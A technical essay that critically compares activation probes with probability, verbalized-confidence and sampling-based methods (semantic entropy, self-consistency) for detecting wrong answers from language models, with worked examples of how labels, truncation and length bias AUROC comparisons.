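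The odd results on NLI with base Mistral-7B show how much labels can matter. The mean logit of the answer tokens scores 0.93, above the 0.84 of the probe at the exact answer, but their mean probability ranks the answers almost perfectly backwards. Training sets the direction of a probe's score, while the direction of a baseline's score rests on the assumption that low probability means error. A researcher with a few dozen labels would notice the mistake and reverse the mean probability, which would change the probe's lead over that baseline from 0.82 to −0.14.

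Orgad and colleagues conclude that their probe consistently outperforms all the other baselines. This holds in their main table, but not on TriviaQA or NLI with base Mistral-7B. The appendix lists fourteen untrained scores for each dataset, and comparing the probe with whichever did best on the test data slightly favours the baselines. That could easily explain the probe's deficit of 0.01 on TriviaQA, but not its deficit of 0.09 on NLI.

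### Ranking answers to the same question

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had every method score the same short answers, so the methods were compared on identical text. They gave about 1,700 questions to each of three instruct models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each question was about a person's spouse, a musician's record label, a product's manufacturer or a book's author. For each question, they collected a greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. If the reference answer wasn't among them, they added it. Another language model then labeled each candidate by comparing it with the reference.

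They measured how well a method ranks the candidates for one question with

K = (correct–wrong pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all correct–wrong pairs).

This is like AUROC, except that it compares only answers to the same question. A method can't do well just by detecting hard questions.

In one example, the question is which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's candidate answers included two correct ones ("Volvo Buses" and "Volvo") and four wrong ones, three of which mentioned BMW. This gave eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probability of the answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five, and the probe ranked all eight.

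The probe had the highest average K in all twelve combinations of model and question type. P(True) always came second, ahead of the answer's probability with or without an adjustment for length. On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than P(True)'s, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so if P(True) had a K of 0.60, a 40% gap would mean a K of 0.84 for the probe.

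K makes the gap look a little larger because it counts a tie as a failure, while AUROC would count it as half a success. In the Volvo example, P(True) gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a score of 0.980. With half a point for that tie, P(True) would score 5.5 out of 8 instead of 5, and the probe's relative lead would fall from 60% to 45%. The effect over the whole dataset depends on how often P(True) produces ties.

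The probes also had labeled examples, which P(True) lacked. Gekhman and colleagues trained each probe on 2,000 questions of the same four types, with one correct and one wrong answer to each, and used about 200 more to choose the layer. Using these labels to recalibrate P(True) wouldn't improve its K, because K depends only on the order of the scores. Adding labeled examples to the prompt could change the order, as could a regression that combined P(True) with the answer's probability, but the comparison included neither. The 40% therefore measures the combined benefit of activations and training.

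A second possible problem is that the probe may have learned in part to prefer clean, standard names. In training, every correct answer was a greedy answer that exactly matched the reference, while the wrong answers were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual text more likely. The reference answers that the researchers added to the test candidates are also clean, standard names. A simple check would be to train a probe on the answers without the questions and measure its K.

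The candidate set also puts the answer's probability at a disadvantage. In 64% of questions on average, the model never produced the reference answer in 1,000 samples. Such answers almost always have a very low probability, so any ranking by probability will put them near the bottom. P(True) doesn't have this disadvantage, so it is the more informative comparison for the probe here.

Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples, and included the comparison missing from the earlier experiment with 30 samples. Greedy decoding was right 21.2% of the time. Picking the answer with the highest probability raised this to 22.3%, and picking the answer the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. So although the probe ranked answers much better than probabilities did, choosing answers with it was only 1.4 percentage points more accurate. One reason is that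 more than half of the questions had no correct answer among the samples.

### Verbalized confidence

P(True) and verbalized confidence are separate measures, and their values can differ. A model could assign a probability of 60% to "True" and still write "95% confident".

Orgad and colleagues didn't test verbalized confidence, so their results don't show whether probes beat it. Gekhman and colleagues tried asking for scores on several numerical scales, got poor results, and used P(True) instead.

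*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Five open models answered questions on factual recall, logic and maths, then estimated the probability that their answers were correct. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt asking for this estimate, just before the model wrote it. Both methods therefore used the same question, answer and instructions, and the estimate depended on the activations that the probes read. The probes' AUROC was higher than that of the models' estimates by 0.10 on factual recall, 0.07 on maths and 0.15 on logic.

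The probes were only moderately accurate, with average AUROCs of 0.756 on factual recall, 0.668 on maths and 0.722 on logic. Subtracting their leads over verbalized confidence puts verbalized confidence at roughly 0.66, 0.60 and 0.57, if the leads and the averages cover the same answers. Kale didn't probe the exact answer token, so these figures don't show how well a probe would have done there.

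Kale also reports that the probes had much lower calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual share of correct answers. That comparison is less fair because the probes were trained on about 1,000 labeled answers, while verbalized confidence was not corrected using labeled answers. If a model always outputs "90%" and is right 60% of the time, anyone with some labeled answers could remove the calibration error by replacing every "90%" with "60%", but the score would still be useless for picking out the wrong answers. The lead in AUROC is better evidence because a correction like this can't change it.

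Labels might still explain part of the probes' lead, but other evidence suggests they don't explain all of it. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites probes with AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 on questions where verbalized confidence is near chance. It also reports that entropy computed from the model's logits, which needs no labels, does much better than verbalized confidence. The logits therefore contain information about errors that is missing from the model's verbalized confidence.

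One reason may be that models use few distinct ratings. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the prompt shows the model a multiple-choice question and its own earlier answer, and offers ten ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Suppose a model rates all of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones "Almost certain". Every lower rating identifies a real error, but the AUROC is only 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, because 70% of the pairs of one correct and one wrong answer are tied. A researcher could break the ties by reading the probability of each rating, but that requires access to the model's output scores.

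Another possible reason is that verbalized confidence measures something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared it with calibrated token probabilities and with the model's later decision to answer or abstain. After he removed the part of verbalized confidence that the token probabilities could explain, the rest still predicted whether the model would abstain, but it predicted correctness barely better than chance.

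This would also explain a result in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026). Linear probes on Qwen2.5-7B explained up to 55% of the variation in the model's accuracy and 85% of the variation in its verbalized confidence, but the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions. A probe trained on correctness therefore does not simply detect the confidence score the model is about to write.

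*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that verbalized confidence depends on how the prompt asks for it, although less so in larger models. Most benchmarks use only one prompt, according to *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026). If a researcher tries several layers for the probe but only one prompt for verbalized confidence, part of the probe's lead may come from the extra tuning. Choosing the best of five or ten prompts on the validation data would take little compute.

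Scores based on activations can also fail badly on individual answers. One example in *Calibration Is Not Enough* asks which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. A score computed from the activations was 0.90 for the wrong answer, "Convex", but only 0.77 for "Concave lens" and 0.78 for "Concave". The score was at least similar for the two correct answers, which mean the same thing, while the likelihood of the answer was 0.59 for one and 0.82 for the other.

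### How labels and length can favour the probe

A matched comparison also depends on good labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested this by scoring the same detectors under two sets of labels. One set used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a response shares with the reference answer in the same order, and counted responses scoring below 0.3 as hallucinations. For the other, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response had the right meaning.

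ROUGE-L penalises long responses. If the reference is "Hartford" and an n-word response contains it once, the score is

2 / (n + 1).

"The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" has six words, so it scores 2/7, or about 0.29, and counts as a hallucination.

The choice of labels changed which detector looked best. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.852 with the ROUGE labels and only 0.584 with the GPT-4o-mini labels. Semantic entropy rose from fourth of six detectors to first, although its AUROC fell from 0.836 to 0.729. The paper reports perplexity's drop as 45.9%, but that figure divides by the lower score, and the drop from the original score is 31%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, however, perplexity's AUROC rose from 0.733 to 0.789.

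In a test of 200 answers, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini far more often than with ROUGE. The researchers chose the answers so that the two methods disagreed on many of them. The test therefore shows which method to trust when they conflict, but it exaggerates how often ROUGE is wrong.

None of the detectors in *The Illusion of Progress* was a trained probe or verbalized confidence. But a bad labeling rule should be a bigger problem in a comparison between those two, because a probe can learn the rule's mistakes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the rule also marks 100 of the correct ones as wrong because they are long. Verbalized confidence has a true AUROC of 0.70, and so would a probe trained on accurate labels. Verbalized confidence can't distinguish the 100 long answers from other correct ones, so its measured AUROC is

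(500 × 0.70 + 100 × 0.50) / 600 ≈ 0.67.

If the probe learns from the rule to give long correct answers the highest error scores, and otherwise ranks answers as well as before, its measured AUROC is

(500 × 0.70 + 100 × 1) / 600 = 0.75.

The bad labels have made the probe worse at detecting errors, even though it now appears to lead by 0.08. It ranks a fifth of the correct answers above every wrong one, so its true AUROC is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56. Random labeling mistakes instead pull both scores towards 0.5 and make a real lead look smaller.

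This could have affected Kale's factual results, because Kale counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched an accepted reference after minor clean-up. Gekhman and colleagues found that exact matching recognised only 19% to 40% of the correct answers in their samples, depending on the type of question. Those samples included many unusual phrasings, so the rule would probably miss fewer of the greedy answers that Kale used. Still, some of the probes' lead of 0.10 on factual recall may come from detecting answers in the wrong format. The lead of 0.15 on logic is more trustworthy, because there the rule compared only the model's final answer with the correct one.

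Orgad and colleagues counted a response as correct if the correct answer appeared anywhere in it before a wrong alternative, which mostly kept extra words from causing a right answer to be marked wrong.

Length can predict errors even when the labels are good. With the GPT-4o-mini labels, *The Illusion of Progress* found that response length alone had an average AUROC of 0.693 for Mistral, compared with 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, length scored 0.671 and perplexity 0.784. A comparison therefore needs a length baseline too. Ideally, the researcher would combine length and token probabilities in one regression, then add the probe's score.

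*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* tests whether activations improve on a baseline of surface features such as length and token confidence. Once the baseline also included question difficulty, activations from early in the reasoning added little in comparisons between answers to different questions. They still helped distinguish correct from wrong answers to the same question.

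## Comparing probes with sampling methods on equal terms

Sampling methods don't rely on a single token, but researchers still have to choose which text to use when measuring how far ten responses agree. They can compare the whole responses, the first sentences or only the answers. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, cutting each response after its first sentence raises the average AUROC of semantic entropy for one model from 0.53, barely better than chance, to 0.75.

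### Whole responses and extracted answers

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han et al., 2024) describes how researchers usually group responses by meaning to compute semantic entropy. A second model puts two responses in the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too.

Suppose a model gives these five responses when asked for the capital of Connecticut:

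- Hartford, an iconic city on the Connecticut River.
- Hartford, where Mark Twain once lived.
- Hartford, known for its insurance companies.
- Hartford, the largest city in the state.
- Hartford. The capital of Massachusetts is Boston.

All five give the same answer, but no two of them entail each other, because each adds something that the others leave out. Clustering the whole responses therefore produces five groups of one, with an entropy of

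−5 × (0.2 ln 0.2) = ln 5 ≈ 1.61,

which is the highest possible value for five responses. Clustering the extracted answers produces one group, with an entropy of −1 × ln 1 = 0.

If the model had named five different cities, the entropy would be 1.61 with either method. So clustering whole responses can give the same score to a question the model answers consistently and one where it guesses.

Extraction fixes this only if it is consistent. If the extractor returns "Hartford" four times and "Hartford, an iconic city" once, a strict entailment test splits the answers into groups of four and one, and the entropy rises from 0 to 0.50. That single mistake changes the score for the whole question, whereas a probe that reads a few words too far loses some accuracy on one response.

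### How truncation changes the sampling scores

For each question, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* draws ten samples at a temperature of 1. It generates the answer to be judged separately, at a temperature of 0.1, which makes that answer nearly deterministic. The table gives average AUROCs over five question-answering datasets, before and after first-sentence truncation. Predictive entropy is calculated from the probabilities of the samples, and EigenScore measures how widely their activations spread. Sampling methods generally have no reading position, but EigenScore uses the activations at the last token of each sample.

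| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 → 0.749 | 0.656 → 0.658 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 → 0.764 | 0.674 → 0.756 |
| EigenScore | 0.550 → 0.776 | 0.714 → 0.740 |
| Lexical similarity | 0.620 → 0.819 | 0.690 → 0.739 |
| Probe | 0.725 → 0.875 | 0.853 → 0.869 |

The paper truncates both the probe's text and the samples. On Llama, the probe then leads semantic entropy by 0.126, compared with 0.194 without truncation. Truncating only the probe's text would increase the lead to 0.344, while truncating only the samples would put semantic entropy ahead by 0.024.

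The Connecticut example suggests why semantic entropy does so badly on Llama's whole responses. Llama often writes until it reaches the 30-token limit, so the ten samples may end up in ten separate groups for most questions. The entropy would then be ln 10, or 2.30, whether the answer was right or wrong, and most pairs of right and wrong answers would tie. Ties can't explain the AUROC of 0.445 on HotpotQA, however, where the samples disagreed slightly more when the judged answer was correct.

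Truncation barely helps semantic entropy on Mistral, which usually stops after one sentence anyway. Semantic entropy's AUROC falls slightly on SQuAD and PsiLoQA, and the probe's lead over it grows from 0.197 to 0.211.

Part of that remaining lead may still come from the choice of text, because a first sentence can contain more than the answer. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Mistral replied, "No, Scott Derrickson is American and Ed Wood is Canadian." A sample that said "No" but called Wood British would go into a different group, although it gives the same answer to the question. The paper doesn't cluster extracted answers, so we can't tell from its results how much of the 0.211 would remain if it did.

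Lexical similarity, which measures word overlap, comes closest to the probe on Llama after truncation, trailing it by 0.057. The paper defines it as overlap with "the reference", which would make it unusable without the correct answer. But the paper also says it computes this score on the truncated samples, so the score probably measures how much the samples resemble each other. If so, a crude count of shared words detects errors better than semantic entropy for both models, which is another reason to doubt that clustering sentences makes the best use of the samples.

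### Uncertainty about the question and errors in one answer

Semantic entropy measures how uncertain the model is about a question, while an error probe estimates whether one particular answer is wrong. If seven of ten samples name Hartford, two New Haven and one Bridgeport, the entropy is 0.80 whether the user received "Hartford" or "Bridgeport".

Self-consistency can score the judged answer by the share of the same samples that agree with it. Hartford then gets 0.7 and Bridgeport 0.1.

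The choice between these scores can decide a comparison. Suppose the model answers a second, harder question with ten different names, one of them correct, and a researcher scores all twenty responses to the two questions. There are 8 correct and 12 wrong responses, which make 96 pairs. Semantic entropy ranks 63 pairs correctly and 3 incorrectly, and it ties on the other 30, since it can't separate two answers to the same question. Its AUROC is

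(63 + 0.5 × 30) / 96 ≈ 0.81.

The agreement share ranks 84 pairs correctly and 2 incorrectly, with 10 ties, for an AUROC of

(84 + 0.5 × 10) / 96 ≈ 0.93.

A probe with an AUROC of 0.88 on these responses would perform better than one sampling score and worse than the other, although both scores use the same samples.

The difference is usually smaller when the judged answer comes from greedy decoding, because that answer is often the most common one among the samples. But the two scores can still rank answers differently by risk. If the samples for one question split evenly between two answers, the entropy is 0.69 and each answer has a share of 0.5. If the samples for another question split seven, one, one and one, the entropy rises to 0.94 and the leading answer's share rises to 0.7. The second question is therefore riskier than the first by semantic entropy but less risky by agreement share.

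The greedy answer can also differ from most of the samples. If nine samples name Hartford and the greedy answer matches the tenth, New Haven, the entropy is low, at 0.33, but the share of samples that match the greedy answer is only 0.1. This may be common in arithmetic. When Orgad and colleagues drew 30 samples per question, greedy decoding with base Mistral-7B solved 25% of the Math problems, while the most common answer was right for 49%. The two answers must have differed on at least 24% of the problems, and semantic entropy would not detect that disagreement.

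Because neither score can detect a mistake that the model makes every time, such mistakes put a ceiling on the AUROC. Suppose that they make up 30% of the wrong answers, and that the model also repeats every correct answer in all its samples. Even if the samples disagree on all the other wrong answers, the AUROC can't exceed

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85,

because the repeated mistakes tie with the correct answers. A probe has no such limit, since the activations at a repeated mistake may differ from those at a repeated correct answer. To find out whether probes use this advantage, researchers could compare their AUROCs on only those questions where all the samples agree.

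### Studies that compare both methods

Orgad and colleagues' tables of detection results include no sampling method, so their claim that the probe beats the baselines doesn't cover semantic entropy or self-consistency. Their closest test compares using a probe to pick one of 30 answers with picking the most common answer. That test measures how well a method chooses among answers, which is a different task from flagging a wrong one.

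They also used the 30 samples to sort TriviaQA questions by how the model behaved, then trained probes to predict each question's category from the greedy response. The probes identified questions to which the model had given more than ten different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, depending on the model. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model had repeated the same wrong answer in at least half of the samples.

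So the activations of one response contain a lot of information about whether more samples would disagree, and much less about whether the model would keep repeating a mistake. This is some evidence against the idea that probes detect errors that sampling misses. It isn't conclusive, because these probes had to separate one type of question from all the others, which is harder than separating repeated mistakes from correct answers alone.

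*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* compares probes with semantic entropy, but in each test the two methods use different text. The table gives the AUROC of the linear probe, then that of semantic entropy. HealthBench consists of medical questions.

| Dataset | Text the probe scores | Text that sampling compares | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
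| TriviaQA | The answer | Full responses | 0.918 / 0.910 | 0.948 / 0.810 |
| MATH | The whole response | Extracted answers | 0.845 / 0.852 | 0.864 / 0.793 |
| LongFact | One entity | New continuations | 0.854 / 0.719 | 0.867 / 0.714 |
| HealthBench | One entity | New continuations | 0.856 / 0.654 | 0.873 / 0.604 |

On TriviaQA, the probe has the advantage of working on the extracted answer. It uses the highest score among the answer's tokens, while semantic entropy clusters ten full responses. If those responses contain much besides the answer, the extra text could explain part of the 0.138 gap between the two methods on the 70B model.

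The researchers sampled five responses to each TriviaQA question and kept only the questions where all five were correct or all five were wrong. A question that the model gets right half the time has about a 6% chance of being kept, and one that it gets right 90% of the time has a 59% chance. This filter removes most of the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so the result is weak evidence of whether either method can tell right answers from wrong ones on those questions. The filter also makes errors easier to detect than they are on ordinary trivia questions.

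The setup on MATH favours semantic entropy. A language model extracts the final answer from each of ten samples, and semantic entropy clusters only those answers. The probe, which was not trained on maths, uses its highest score at any token in the whole solution. The two methods still perform about equally on the 8B model, where their AUROCs differ by 0.007. With 500 problems, each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so this difference is too small to be meaningful. On the 70B model, the probe leads by 0.071, which is less likely to be due to chance. This lead is better evidence for the probe than its larger lead on TriviaQA, because the MATH setup favours semantic entropy.

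Long responses have no single answer to extract, so the researchers adapted semantic entropy. For each entity, they cut the response just before it and had the model continue ten times from there. They then clustered the continuations. This ties the samples to one place in the text, but it creates three new problems:

- A continuation can be up to twice as long as the entity. If the entity is "1948", the samples might all begin with that year and then differ in the next few words, which would count as disagreement.
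- The score doesn't depend on whether any continuation matches the entity that the model originally wrote. Ten samples that agree on 1952 would make a wrong "1948" look safe.
- The text before the cut may already contain the mistake. After "Anne Rice was born on", the samples may all agree on her birthday, even though the question was about Stephenie Meyer.

The first two problems are easy to fix by extracting the entity from each continuation and counting how many match the original. Without those fixes, the probe's leads of 0.13 to 0.27 on long responses probably overstate its advantage. On LongFact with the 8B model, semantic entropy (0.719) does worse than the perplexity of the least likely token in the entity (0.760), which requires no sampling.

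In a matched test, the probe would read the extracted answer, and the sampling score would be the share of answers extracted from the samples that agree with it. This would require only a small change on MATH, where the samples' answers are already available. The researchers would also need to extract the greedy answer, limit the probe to its tokens, and count the matching samples. The probe would still benefit from labeled training data, so a regression on the agreement share and the entropy would be a useful additional baseline.

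### Probes that predict disagreement

A probe can also learn to predict the semantic entropy that sampling would measure. Kossen and colleagues call this a semantic entropy probe. Like an error probe, it is a logistic regression on one activation, but its training labels are "high entropy" and "low entropy" instead of "wrong" and "correct".

To make the labels, they generated a greedy answer to each question, stored its activations, drew ten more samples at a temperature of 1 and computed the semantic entropy of those samples. They then split the scores into high and low at the cutoff that minimised the total squared distance between each score and its group's average. With entropies of 0, 0.3, 0.8, 1.8 and 2.1, for example, the cutoff falls between 0.8 and 1.8. The labels don't depend on knowing the correct answers, so any set of questions can serve as training data. Once trained, the probe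 needs only one response, or just the prompt.

They tried probes at the last token of the prompt and at the last token of the response before the end marker. On short answers, the probes at the end of the response predicted high or low entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model, dataset and layer. The probes at the end of the prompt did only slightly worse.

We should expect this small difference because the target, semantic entropy, is a property of the question. The model's activations at the end of the prompt already contain everything that determines how its samples will be distributed. The written answer can make that information easier to extract, but it isn't necessary.

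Probe accuracy generally rose toward the later layers on short answers of about 15 characters, but peaked more often at intermediate layers on full sentences of about 100 characters, which were tested with Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B. Kossen and colleagues give the usual explanation, that the last layers mostly prepare the next token.

A probe can also get a high AUROC by recognising the type of question. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, the probes for Llama 2 7B did very well even at early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ contains many yes–no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy. A probe can score well on BioASQ by detecting these questions.

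"Semantic Entropy Probes" tested whether its probe relies on the wording of the question by adding a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA prompt. With the passages, Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which had been concentrated around 0.9, also fell, although its training data contained no passages. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't respond only to the question's wording. But the result shows only that predictions shifted across the whole set of questions, and adding a long passage could change the activations for other reasons. A more demanding test would check whether the probe can identify the questions the model is still uncertain about with the passage.

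### Can a disagreement probe detect errors?

Kossen and colleagues then used the semantic entropy probe's score to predict whether answers were wrong, and compared it with an error probe at the same token. On familiar datasets, the two were about equally good. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 0.028 in favour of the semantic entropy probe to 0.020 against it. On unfamiliar datasets, the semantic entropy probe was better in all six combinations, by 0.022 to 0.105.

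The paper describes the test on unfamiliar data in two incompatible ways. According to the text, the probes are trained on one dataset and tested on the others, but according to a figure caption, they are trained on all the datasets except the one used for testing. The first version is harder, because a probe trained on one dataset is more likely to learn that dataset's quirks.

One explanation the paper offers is that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so it should be easier to detect than correctness, which depends on outside facts. Another is that error probes learn cues that only work on the dataset they were trained on, such as which subjects the model knows poorly. A third possibility is that the labels differ between datasets. For short answers, the researchers measured correctness by word overlap with the reference answer, and each dataset has its own style of reference.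 An error probe could learn which answers score poorly against that style, but a semantic entropy probe is trained without the references.

The choice of token may also have helped the semantic entropy probe on full-sentence answers. The last token is likely to be a full stop, some distance from the answer itself, which usually makes an error probe less accurate. This should affect the semantic entropy probe less, since it estimates uncertainty about the question and does almost as well before the model starts answering. Kossen and colleagues didn't try the exact answer token, so we don't know whether an error probe would match the semantic entropy probe there.

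Sampling still detected errors better than either kind of probe on the unfamiliar datasets. A semantic entropy probe that learned its training labels perfectly would also miss repeated mistakes, because the labels mark those questions as low entropy.

A later paper, *SEReDeEP* (2025), adds semantic entropy probes to a detector for models that answer from retrieved documents. It reports that replacing sampling with a probe lowers precision by about 10%.

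How many generations a probe saves over direct sampling depends on how many answers a user wants to check. Training a semantic entropy probe on 5,000 questions, with ten samples each, takes 50,000 extra generations. Direct sampling would need the same number to check the first 5,000 answers, and ten more for every answer after that.
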